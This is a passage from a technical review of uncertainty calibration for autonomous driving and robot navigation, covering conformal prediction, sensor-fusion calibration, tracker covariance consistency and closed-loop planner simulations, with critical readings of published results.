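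Density-aware scaling tries to lower scores only where the input is unfamiliar. The version in *Query2Uncertainty* takes the detector's internal description of each candidate object, a list of 256 numbers, and estimates how common such descriptions were among correctly detected training objects. With d for the standardized logarithm of that density, the temperature becomes

T(d) = T · [1 + γ · tanh(s · d)]

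where the fit on calibration data determines T and s. This assumes that unfamiliar descriptions go with wrong scores and that the relation found on familiar data continues outside them. The tanh term keeps the temperature between (1 − γ) · T and (1 + γ) · T, so that a few outliers can't cause huge corrections. But a temperature with an upper limit can't prevent the growth of scores that Hein and colleagues described for ReLU networks.

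The measured gains were modest. Density information lowered the error by only about 0.002 under corruption in the table above, but from 0.051 to 0.036 in the move from Boston to Singapore. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a related method and found large improvements on some tasks, little effect on many and worse calibration on others.

In their study, averaging an ensemble of three networks improved calibration under shift with every correction tested. Recalibrating each network before averaging worked better under shift than recalibrating the average, but on familiar data the reverse was often true. An ensemble can detect a problem only when its members disagree, and networks trained on the same images may all mistake the same poster for a person. Each additional network also adds its full share of computation in the vehicle.

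### Split conformal prediction

The methods so far try to make a probability correct. Conformal prediction instead outputs a set of classes or a region of space that contains the true answer at a chosen rate. It doesn't require the network's scores or variances to be right, or the errors to be Gaussian.

The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with n held-out cases and a measure of error, such as the distance between predicted and true position. For an acceptable failure rate α, engineers sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the error q at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The region for a new case is every position within q of the prediction.

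With 99 held-out pedestrians and α = 0.1, the rank is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m, the region is a circle with a radius of 0.8 m. The proof needs only one idea. If the new pedestrian's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and then the circle contains her. So

P(truth in region) ≥ 1 − α

The "equally likely" step relies on exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new case would be just as probable in any other order. This holds if all the cases are drawn independently from one distribution, but not if the held-out cases came from clear days and the new case is a pedestrian in fog.

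The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases. If 10% of scenes are foggy, coverage of 93% in clear scenes and 63% in fog averages to 90%. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual input from finite data, unless it outputs useless regions that cover everything. The guarantee can also fail for a selected group, such as the pedestrians who trigger braking, because they are not a random sample.

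A planner can use a conformal region directly by keeping the vehicle out of it, which also avoids probability dilution. A Bayesian filter can't use the region as a likelihood. Small failure rates again need a lot of data. For α = 0.001, if there are fewer than 999 held-out cases, the rank exceeds n and the only valid region is the whole space.

### Adjusting the failure rate during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped exchangeability. Their method constructs each region with a working failure rate α_t and changes it after every outcome:

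α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the truth fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which enlarges the next region, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when there are nine successes for every miss.

After N outcomes, the share of misses differs from α by at most

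(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (N · γ)

whatever happens to the data. The bound follows from the update rule, which can never push α_t far outside the range from 0 to 1, because a rate below 0 produces a region that covers everything and so cannot miss. If α_1 is 0.1, the bound is 0.09 after 1,000 outcomes and 0.009 after 10,000. It says nothing about any particular moment. A vehicle could miss far too often in fog and make up for it with needlessly large regions in sunshine. The reaction takes time, too. When coverage suddenly drops to 63%, α_t falls by 0.0027 per outcome on average, so it needs about 20 outcomes to halve. A larger γ is faster but makes the regions jump in size.

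The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. A vehicle can check a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds by waiting and comparing it with her measured position, as long as it is still tracking her and measures her position accurately. But nobody in the vehicle supplies the true label for an object's class or existence. A pedestrian the detector never found produces no err_t, so the working rate could drift upwards while the detector misses people.

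### Local calibration from camera images

Marques and Berenson's method, OCULAR, uses separate bounds for situations that look different. It corrects a model of how a robot moves rather than calibrating a detector. The model predicts the robot's next state with a Gaussian covariance, and it is accurate on normal ground but far too confident on slippery ground.

OCULAR projects a depth image and a labelled camera image onto the ground in front of the robot. A small network compresses this map into a few numbers, and the method adds the robot's velocity and planned acceleration. A decision tree divides these inputs into groups in which the motion model makes errors of similar size. Split conformal prediction then uses held-out data to find an error bound for each group, and OCULAR scales the Gaussian covariance to match. At run time, the robot looks up the group for its current view.

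Simulations tested how often 90% prediction regions contained the robot's next state. The ordinary conformal method used calibration data from the test map, whereas OCULAR used data only from other maps. The table shows coverage on one of the four planar maps and on one of three snowy roads with a simulated camera.

| Method | Planar map, normal ground | Planar map, slippery | Snowy road, normal ground | Snowy road, slippery |
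| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 89.9% | 6.4% | 90.0% | 56.7% |
| One conformal bound | 100.0% | 69.7% | 99.1% | 85.9% |
| OCULAR | 90.6% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 90.6% |

A single bound produced regions that were too large on normal ground and too small on slippery ground. On the normal ground of the planar map, they were 50 times as large as necessary. In planning tests on the four planar maps, with 30 runs each, the robot with a single bound never completed the course because every candidate path appeared to collide, so the planner could not separate good paths from bad ones. With OCULAR, the robot slowed down on slippery ground and completed every run.

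The motion model had not been trained on slippery ground, but the calibration data included slippery ground from the other maps. OCULAR therefore still assumes exchangeability, and it would put black ice that looks like wet asphalt in the wrong group. The guarantee covers only one time step, and the planner used a rule of thumb to look several steps ahead. Marques and Berenson also gave the robot correct depth and class labels for every pixel. A real vehicle would need a network to produce those labels, and errors in fog or at night could cause OCULAR to use the wrong bound.

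## Tests of fusion and tracking on recorded sensor data

A planner receives a map, a fused detection or a track, each of which combines many network outputs. Combining them can introduce errors even if every score is calibrated, so a team also has to test the combined output. Several studies have done this, mostly on recorded data. Most report only the fused output's accuracy, and a few also check its probabilities or error sizes.

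### A calibrated network and an overconfident map

Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, built labelled maps from ScanNet, a collection of indoor recordings from a camera that also measures depth. Such a map divides a room into small cubes called voxels. In every frame, a network gives each pixel a score for each of 20 classes, such as chair or wall, and a fusion rule combines the scores of all the pixels that fall on the same voxel. The most widely used rule multiplies the scores, which follows from Bayes' rule if the readings are conditionally independent and the classes have equal priors. In an example from the paper, 50 neighbouring views each give one class a score of 0.49 and another 0.51. Multiplying the scores yields 0.88 for the second class, although each view separated the two classes by only 0.02.

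Marques and colleagues tested whether calibrating the network first would prevent this. Using two networks, they fitted a temperature on 21 scans and built maps of 100 others with the multiplication rule.

| Network | Correction | Error for pixels | Error for voxels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segformer | None | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer | Temperature fitted to pixels | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer | Temperature fitted to voxels | 0.546 | 0.176 |
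| ESANet | None | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | Temperature fitted to pixels | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | Temperature fitted to voxels | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Calibrating the pixel scores made almost no difference to the map. The scores had needed only a small correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration would help a network with badly inflated scores. But a reasonably calibrated network still produced a very overconfident map.

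The temperature fitted to voxels worked much better because it flattened the pixel scores so much that their product was about right. This is a form of tempering, and its weakness, as described earlier, is that the right amount depends on the number of views. A camera that stays longer in one corner of a room collects many more views there than elsewhere, and one temperature can't suit both places.

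The error in the table is computed separately for each true class of voxel and then averaged over the classes, so that walls and floors don't dominate the average. It is useful for comparing methods, but it is not the average gap between score and frequency, and even a calibrated score can have a large error. If 90% of voxels are wall and a network labels every voxel "wall" with a score of 0.9, the score is calibrated. But the gap is 0.1 for wall voxels and 0.9 for the rest, which averages to 0.5. Marques and colleagues chose the measure partly to penalize such uninformative predictions.

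They also compared multiplication with averaging the scores, taking their geometric mean, and counting each view as one vote for its top class. Multiplication was among the worst calibrated, and averaging generally did well. Across all the combinations they tried, better calibration tended to come with lower accuracy. Fitting a separate temperature for each class often reduced accuracy a lot while improving calibration only modestly.

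The paper's own method uses 79 annotated scans to learn a rule for combining scores from different views. One fitted number moves the rule from multiplying the scores towards taking their geometric mean, and another moves it towards the ordinary average. Each pixel also gets a weight that depends on its predicted class, its distance from the camera and the viewing angle. The learned rule was usually more accurate or better calibrated than the others, and it assigned less confidence to its mistakes than multiplication did. The weights can correct for a network that is unreliable at long range, but they can't detect when two views repeat the same error.

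*Uncertainty-aware Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2024) reports that its evidential mapping method had the lowest Brier score among the three-dimensional continuous mapping methods it compared on two off-road datasets. The Brier score also improves when a map is more accurate, so this result alone doesn't establish that the probabilities are better calibrated.

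Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a robot more successful. Marques and colleagues tested their maps in a simulated robot that had to find objects such as a chair in an unknown building. It succeeded in 60.4% of 500 episodes with averaging and in about 60% with multiplication. They present this as an improvement, but the standard error was 2.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They had also tuned the detection threshold separately for each version, which can compensate for scores that are uniformly too high.

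### Ten images of one traffic sign

As a vehicle approaches a traffic sign, the sign appears larger and easier to read in later images. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested how to estimate the probability of error after several such images. The study used real image series from Germany and added artificial rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other effects, in combinations chosen from weather records and street locations.

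The network misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over all the images so far in a series reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% after ten images. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote over ten images would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate was at least 37 times as high because rain or a dirty lens affects the whole series.

Groß and colleagues kept the majority vote and compared five ways of computing its uncertainty, the stated probability that the vote is wrong. The table gives the Brier score, how much of it comes from miscalibration, and how much of that miscalibration comes from overconfidence. Lower is better in every column.

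| Uncertainty of the fused answer | Brier score | Miscalibration | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty of the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Product over all images | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Smallest in the series | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Largest in the series | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | less than 0.000001 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The product assumes independent errors and was by far the most overconfident method. Its miscalibration, measured as a mean squared gap, was 0.0057, so its stated error typically differed from the observed error by about 7.5 percentage points, which is more than the average error rate. Its Brier score was still slightly better than that of the latest image alone, because it separated easy series from hard ones better. A team that compared only Brier scores would therefore have chosen the product, even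 though it was more dangerous than using the latest image alone.

The product fails partly because it multiplies the uncertainties of all images even when their classifications differ, and not only because the images are dependent. Ten images with an uncertainty of 0.08 each give a product of about 1 in 100 billion, even if six are classified as "60" and four as "80". Bayesian fusion would count the four as evidence against "60", so it should do somewhat better than the product did here.

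The time-series wrapper doesn't use the network's score. It treats the network as a black box and estimates its error rate with a decision tree, which sorts cases by conditions such as rain or darkness. For a series, the tree also takes into account:

- the share of images that agree with the majority
- the number of images so far
- the number of different answers
- the summed certainty of the images that agree.

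Each branch of the tree ends in a group of similar cases, and held-out data give an upper bound on that group's error rate. Two inputs, the share of agreeing images and their summed certainty, were enough to reach the best Brier score, and adding the other two did not improve it.

The wrapper works because it learns from whole series how much a repeated answer should count as evidence. It gave an error bound of 0.72% for 65.9% of cases, at a stated confidence of 99.9%. That confidence is probably too high, because the held-out data contained only 392 original series, each copied 28 times with different weather effects, and a sign that is hard to read in one copy is likely to be hard to read in the others. To use the wrapper, a vehicle would have to measure the rain and the dirt on its lens, and recognize when a new sign has replaced the previous one in view.

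### Camera and thermal detectors

Fusing different sensors should be easier than fusing repeated images, because a camera and a thermal sensor often fail for different reasons. Chen and colleagues used KAIST, a set of street scenes that both kinds of sensor recorded at the same time, to test the Bayesian rule described earlier. The cleaned test set has 2,252 image pairs. Following common practice, the researchers left out people who were partly hidden or less than 55 pixels tall.

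The table gives the miss rate in percent, averaged over nine settings of the score threshold that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image.

| Method | Day | Night | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary camera alone | 14.6 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| Thermal camera alone | 24.6 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| Average of the scores | 21.7 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Average of the logits | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Higher of the two scores | 13.3 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
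| Learned weights | 10.7 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Bayesian sum of the logits | 10.2 | 5.5 | 8.6 |

On KAIST, averaging did worse than either camera alone, although it had been one of the better rules for indoor maps. It helps in a map because dozens of views from one network repeat the same errors, and averaging keeps those errors from accumulating. On KAIST there are only two readings to combine, from different sensors, and averaging ranks a person too low when both detectors found them, as in the earlier example.

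When Chen and colleagues also fused the box positions, adding a third network, which already combined both images, lowered the miss rate further, from 8.5% to 7.7%. The third network's errors can't be independent of the others', so Chen and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian rule works well even when its independence assumption fails. This is true for ranking detections, which is all the miss rate measures, but they did not report the calibration of the fused scores.

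### Scores from different vehicles

Calibration is more important when a fusion program compares scores from unrelated networks. Vehicles from different manufacturers could share detections by radio, for example to reveal a pedestrian behind a parked van, but their detectors may score confidence on very different scales. In *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed that each manufacturer calibrate its own detector on a public dataset, so that vehicles can exchange boxes and corrected scores without revealing their networks.

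The test data are simulated, not recorded. In each of 73 driving scenes, two to seven vehicles scanned their surroundings with LiDAR. The receiving vehicle always used the same detector, while the others used either the same design from a different stage of training or a different design. The table gives average precision.

| Detector in the other vehicles | No sharing | Raw scores | Calibrated scores | Calibrated scores, new box selection |
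| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same design, other training stage | 0.602 | 0.691 | 0.734 | 0.750 |
| Different design | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.776 | 0.784 |

Calibration alone added 4 to 5 percentage points. The receiving vehicle's detector was underconfident, so non-maximum suppression deleted its good boxes in favour of worse ones with higher scores. Putting the detectors' scores on a common scale prevented this, and any common scale would have worked, even if the scores were not true probabilities.

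The new box selection method replaces non-maximum suppression. It raises the score of each box that overlaps with other high-scoring boxes, then keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster. This improves accuracy, but it counts agreement between vehicles as evidence even if the vehicles run similar networks that make similar mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also report that their calibration function did better than Platt and temperature scaling. That comparison looks unfair because they define both standard methods on the score itself, whereas engineers normally apply them to the logit. With a score between 0 and 1 as input, their version of temperature scaling can't output less than 0.5, so it can't mark a detection as probably false. The benefit of calibrating at all doesn't depend on this comparison.

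### Learned weights in fog and snow

Fixed calibration corrects a sensor's scores in the same way even when that sensor has just become unreliable. Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained a network called UMoE to adjust camera and LiDAR scores from case to case. Each detector runs ten times with Monte Carlo dropout, and the variation between runs gives one measure of uncertainty for the class and another for the box. A small network for each sensor processes the score and both measures, and a final network combines the results into new scores for the camera and LiDAR boxes.

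Lou and colleagues found that the raw uncertainties from the camera and LiDAR couldn't be compared directly. In dense fog, box uncertainty rose sharply for false camera detections but fell slightly for false LiDAR detections. The two sensors also describe boxes in different units. A rule that always trusted the sensor with the lower uncertainty could therefore make serious errors.

The system was trained on data from clear weather and tested on data recorded in fog and snow. The table gives average precision in percent for cars in the moderate difficulty category. Both pairs use the same camera detector, RetinaNet.

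| LiDAR detector | Weather | Without UMoE | With UMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SECOND | Clear | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| SECOND | Dense fog | 31.9 | 35.5 |
| SECOND | Snow | 41.1 | 44.3 |
| PointPillars | Clear | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| PointPillars | Dense fog | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| PointPillars | Snow | 40.2 | 40.3 |

The gain in fog is large for both pairs, but the gain in snow almost disappears with PointPillars. The fog test has only 88 scenes. Lou and colleagues repeated training ten times for the SECOND pair and found a statistically significant improvement. A lucky training run is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but an unusual set of scenes still could.

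It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty measures. Lou and colleagues retrained the detectors with an extra loss to obtain these measures. When they removed either measure, or the separate network for each sensor, precision in fog fell only slightly, from 35.5% to between 34.7% and 35.4%. They didn't test the retrained detectors without any uncertainty inputs, so the retraining may account for part of the improvement.

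The repeated runs also slowed RetinaNet from about 40 frames per second to 6, so a vehicle at 50 km/h would travel 2.3 metres between frames instead of 0.35. Like Chen and colleagues, Lou and colleagues did not report whether the new scores are calibrated.

### Good tracks with false covariances

The equivalent test for tracking checks whether a filter's covariance matches its errors. Osterburg and colleagues ran this test on nuScenes, using boxes from the LiDAR detector CenterPoint. Their Kalman filter estimates an object's position, size, velocity and heading. The annotations cover nine of these quantities, so if the covariance matches the errors, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) should average 9 and exceed its 95% limit in 5% of cases.

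The tests compared several fixed settings for the process noise Q and the measurement noise R. AMOTA is a standard measure of tracking accuracy, and its best value is 100.

| Noise settings | AMOTA | Average NEES | Beyond 95% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q and R measured for each class | 71.9 | 49.4 | not reported |
| R measured, Q tuned for each class | 73.5 | 20.4 | 24.6% |
| Q and R tuned for each class | 73.8 | 2,092 | 93.8% |
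| Q and R tuned, shared by all classes | 73.3 | 1,903 | 96.1% |

A search program tuned the trackers by trying many values and keeping those with the highest AMOTA. The most accurate tracker therefore had an almost meaningless covariance, while the most consistent one scored only 0.3 AMOTA points lower. Even the most consistent tracker exceeded the 95% limit about five times as often as it should. It did so 20.4% of the time for cars, 29.4% for pedestrians and 45.1% for buses. Osterburg and colleagues tuned and tested on the same validation data, so all the tuned settings may do worse on new recordings.

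The NEES was still more than five times too high after both Q and R were measured. A likely reason is that the filter assumes independent errors from frame to frame. If only the rear of a truck is visible, the detector will misplace the truck's centre in the same direction in frame after frame, while the filter's estimated uncertainty shrinks each time. A car that brakes also departs from the constant-velocity prediction for several frames. This is the same kind of double counting as in the indoor maps.

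The benchmark could not detect the false covariances, for three reasons. AMOTA compares only the centres of tracked and annotated objects. The tracker matches detections to tracks by box geometry, without using the covariance. The position estimates depend on the ratio between the covariances, not their overall size, as the Kalman section explained. A search for the best AMOTA therefore does not favour the right scale. The allowed variances ran from 0.0001 to 3, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of that range lies below 0.02.

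Such errors would be easier to notice in a tracker that used the covariance to decide which detections are close enough to match. If the covariance were far too small, the tracker would reject correct detections and lose track of objects.

Poly-MOT, an earlier tracker that once led the nuScenes benchmark, is an even more extreme case. With its published noise settings, its computed covariance became invalid, with negative variances in some directions. Its average NEES was about 6 × 10¹⁴, with negative values for some classes, so it can't be compared with the others. Poly-MOT still reached an AMOTA of 72.8. Its average velocity error was 1.25 m/s, compared with 0.26 m/s for the most consistent filter, but this hardly affected its score either. Over two seconds, that velocity error alone would put a planner's prediction of a pedestrian's position off by 2.5 metres.

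The average NEES of 2,092 combines all nine quantities, and the study doesn't give separate values, so the filter may not have understated every kind of error. In a sample scene, its estimated uncertainty was higher than the other filters' for position but lower for velocity and size. A planner that uses only the position covariance would need a separate test of it.

Scaling Q, R and the initial covariance by one constant until the average NEES is 9 wouldn't make the filter consistent. For cars, the best variant had an average NEES of 15. If all its covariances were too small by the same factor and the errors were Gaussian, about a third of cases would exceed the 95% limit. Only a fifth did, so a minority of very large errors must be raising the average. Scaling would make the covariance too large for most cars and leave it too small for that minority.

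### Tracking results with a score-scaled R

Osterburg and colleagues tested only fixed noise settings, so their results don't show how consistent a filter would be if R depended on the detection score. The published evidence on score-dependent R concerns accuracy and is mixed. In FusionSORT, Baisa did not see the gains that Du and colleagues had reported, possibly because the two studies used different detectors. Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that a score-scaled R is correct, because a tracking benchmark can't reveal a wrong overall scale in this case either.

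Chen and colleagues ran a related test on merging overlapping boxes from different detectors. They compared a plain average of the box positions with an average weighted by score, which amounts to assuming that the error variance is inversely proportional to the score. They describe score weighting as marginally better, but in their published results it was slightly worse than the plain average in six of seven comparisons and equal in the seventh. Weighting by a variance that the detector had learned to predict was slightly better than the plain average in all seven. None of these differences exceeded 0.13 percentage points, so they are only weak evidence that a class score is a poor substitute for a measured position error.

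## Closed-loop simulations of planners

A recorded drive can show that a tracker's covariance is wrong, but not whether the error would cause a collision, because the planner can't change what the sensors have already recorded. In a closed-loop simulation, the planner's actions affect what the vehicle encounters next, so researchers can deliberately give the planner a wrong covariance and see what happens. Three studies from 2026 come close to this design. In all three, success varied with the stated uncertainty, but better calibration did not always lead to more success.

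### From one time step to the next

Shah and colleagues point out that an open-loop test puts the vehicle back on its recorded path after every time step. Suppose a planner underestimates the risk from a cyclist and moves 20 cm too close to her in each step. An open-loop test removes that error before the next step, but in a closed loop the errors add up, and the vehicle is a metre too close after five steps. The cyclist may swerve, and the predictor then has to forecast a situation that may not occur in its training data.

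Prediction error alone is a poor guide to closed-loop success. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) compared several predictors on 100 scenes with obstacles. Their position errors varied widely, but paired tests found no difference in success rate. The learned models succeeded in about 70 scenes. The researchers then gave one model wrong values for the vehicle's mass and thrust, shifted in one direction or the other. The shift that gave the lower prediction error also gave the lower success rate.

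### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also fail by being too cautious. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though a feasible path usually exists.

One cause is that forecasts spread out over time. If the standard deviation of a pedestrian's predicted position grows by 0.5 m per second, the region with a 95% chance of containing her has a radius of 4.9 m after four seconds. One person can then block a corridor 6 m wide. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

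Trautman argues that a robot would freeze even if it knew everyone's exact path, for example when people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder. People make room for each other, but a predictor that treats each person separately leaves this out, even if its covariances are calibrated.

Trautman tested robot planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that modelled how people and the robot make room for each other. The cooperative planner did about as well as human remote operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. Excessive caution was sometimes dangerous. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

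### Distorted covariances in a simulated crowd

Serfling and colleagues simulated a small wheeled robot in a corridor 6 m wide and 40 m long, with pedestrians walking along and across it. Judging by the scene labels, the three scenes have 6, 12 and 18 pedestrians. The planner, described earlier, combines uncertainty about the robot's position with uncertainty about where the pedestrians will be.

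Serfling and colleagues made each of these uncertainties either too small or too large. For the pedestrians, the overconfident setting starts from a standard deviation of 1 cm and the underconfident one from 22 cm. The underconfident setting also multiplies the variance by 1.2. If the planner does this at each of its 40 prediction steps, as the published formula implies, the standard deviation exceeds 8 m after two seconds, more than the corridor's width. For localization, they changed the motion noise assumed by the robot's position estimator. They ran each combination at least 100 times and used NEES to check the distortions in the densest scene.

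These are the results for the densest scene:

| Pedestrian prediction | Localization | Success | Travel time | Time steps in collision | Average stated risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 87.7% | 47 s | 4.8% | 0.09% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47.3% | 47 s | 5.3% | 0.04% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95.4% | 57 s | 4.1% | 1.59% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67.3% | 47 s | 4.8% | 0.76% |
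| Default | Default | 78.0% | 48 s | 4.2% | not reported |

"Success" means the robot came within 2 m of its goal, and "collision" means its centre was less than 0.8 m from a pedestrian's. A run can therefore succeed despite collisions. When both uncertainties were too small, successful runs spent an average of 2.3 seconds in collision. The collision rates exclude failed runs, which may have been the worst.

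When prediction was overconfident, the planner estimated collision risks below 0.1%, but 4.8 to 5.3% of time steps were in collision, which is 50 to 130 times the estimated risk. When both uncertainties were too small, the log loss was 1.04. A planner that always estimated a 4.8% risk, regardless of the pedestrians, would have had a log loss of about 0.19.

This gap probably has another cause besides the covariances. As published, the planner computes the probability that a pedestrian's centre is inside a square with sides of 0.8 m around the robot. The collision label applies to anyone within 0.8 m in any direction, an area about three times as large. A pedestrian 0.6 m away counts as a collision but is outside the square. The square would therefore make the stated risk too low even with perfect covariances, although Serfling and colleagues describe it as conservative. This may be why the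 stated risk was below the collision rate in all four combinations, including the one with both uncertainties inflated.

The success rates don't depend on the risk label, but they are hard to interpret too. Success fell from 95.4% to 67.3% when localization also became underconfident. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, because the average stated risk halved and the robot drove faster. Dilution could well have contributed, but the same change in localization caused a larger fall, from 87.7% to 47.3%, when prediction was overconfident. The stated risk was already below 0.1% in that case, so lowering it further can hardly have changed the robot's behaviour much.

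Another possible cause is a less accurate position estimate. The localization program tracks many guesses about where the robot is, and the motion noise setting determines how far they spread as the robot moves. Changing this setting can therefore affect the position estimate as well as its stated uncertainty. The corridor had no landmarks to correct a bad estimate. Success was highest with the lowest noise setting, lower with the default, and lowest with the highest setting. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing the actual localization error for each setting.

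In the sparsest scene, overconfidence did little harm. When the prediction and localization uncertainties were both too small, the robot reached its goal in 99.1% of runs and took 43 seconds. With underconfident prediction and overconfident localization, the success rate was the same, but the robot took 58 seconds, a slowdown that Serfling and colleagues call the freezing robot phenomenon. It was also in collision for 1.6% of time steps, compared with 1.4% when both uncertainties were too small.

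None of the settings was calibrated, including the default, which was the untuned starting point. The experiment therefore compares different errors and can't show how well a planner with correct covariances would do. In the densest scene, the robot with two overconfident inputs had a success rate 10 percentage points higher than the default robot's, but this difference is less than two standard errors.

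### Two trajectory predictors on nuPlan

Shah and colleagues tested planning in road traffic with nuPlan, a benchmark that starts from recorded driving scenes and simulates what follows. They gave the same planner forecasts from Trajectron++, HAICU or a simple rule that every road user keeps a constant velocity. Unlike Trajectron++, HAICU uses class probabilities, but nuPlan has none, so HAICU ran without them. The experiment therefore compares two trained networks and does not test whether passing on class uncertainty helps.

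The main result is nuPlan's closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 1 here. According to *MDG* (2025), the score includes progress, at-fault collisions and staying within the drivable area. *CaRL* (2025) explains that some components are penalties that multiply the rest. The ranges in the table are standard errors.

| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative log-likelihood, 3 s | −1.50 | −1.68 | 40 |
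| ECE, 3 s | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Closed-loop score, 3 s | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Negative log-likelihood, 8 s | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| ECE, 8 s | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Closed-loop score, 8 s | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU is better calibrated and that this makes its plans better. They base this on HAICU's lower log-likelihood and entropy values. But entropy measures only how narrow the forecasts are, not whether they are right, and log-likelihood also depends on accuracy. On ECE, which measures calibration, Trajectron++ does better than HAICU at 3 seconds, and the two are equal at 8 seconds.

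Log-likelihood also didn't predict planning performance consistently. The constant-velocity rule uses a fixed variance of 0.02 m², so a position error of 8 m adds 1,600 to its negative log-likelihood. It is by far the worst predictor by this measure, but plans made with it scored higher than those made with Trajectron++ at 8 seconds and about as high as those made with HAICU at 3 seconds.

The learned predictors differed most clearly at 8 seconds, where Trajectron++ scored 0.24 lower than HAICU. Its forecasts were much wider. If the uncertainty were equal in both directions, the average entropies would correspond to standard deviations of about 2.4 m for Trajectron++ and 0.95 m for HAICU. The planner keeps the vehicle out of an ellipse around each road user, so wide forecasts could make it treat the road as blocked.

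The next experiment casts doubt on this explanation. Shah and colleagues multiplied all predicted covariances by factors from 1/4 to 5 and left the predicted positions unchanged. These are the closed-loop scores:

| Factor | HAICU | Trajectron++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.06 |
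| 2 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.04 |

A factor of 1/4 would make the standard deviations of Trajectron++ about half as large and close to HAICU's, but it raised the score of Trajectron++ only from 0.56 to 0.58. The difference therefore probably comes from something that scaling can't correct, such as the shape of the ellipses or the futures each predictor includes. In one example, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a vehicle behind might turn right.

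HAICU's best score, at a factor of 1/3, is only weak evidence for Shah and colleagues' conclusion that its forecasts were underconfident. The gain of 0.04 is smaller than its standard error of 0.05 if the runs are treated as independent, and 1/3 was the best of eight factors. HAICU's unscaled score was 0.79 in the main test at 8 seconds but 0.73 in the scaling test. If both tests used the same horizon, as the Trajectron++ scores suggest, repeating the test changed the score by 0.06, which is more than scaling did.

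Even a clear peak at 1/3 would not prove underconfidence, because the score rewards progress and smaller covariances let the vehicle drive closer to others. When the factor was reduced from 1 to 1/4, HAICU's progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70, while the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. These differences are also within the noise, but they show how a planner could get a higher score by understating a correct covariance. The NEES of the forecasts would be a more direct test of underconfidence.

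The effect of large factors is somewhat clearer, because the score fell by 0.09 for both predictors when the factor rose from 1 to 5. Shah and colleagues describe Trajectron++ as erratic, which fits its other measures, but scaling affected its closed-loop score much as it did HAICU's. Dilution can't explain the decline, because a larger covariance always enlarges the ellipse the planner must avoid.

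### Training predictors for calibration

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) tried to correct the covariances during training. Gaussian trajectory predictors usually learn by minimizing negative log-likelihood. The researchers argue that this favours position errors that are small relative to the predicted covariance, instead of errors with the spread that a Gaussian implies.

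For a given set of position errors in the training data, negative log-likelihood is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error. Overconfidence probably arises because a network makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, as with class scores.

The new loss function compares the distribution of errors with its theoretical shape:

loss = β · average over c of |F_observed(c) − F(c)| + average position error

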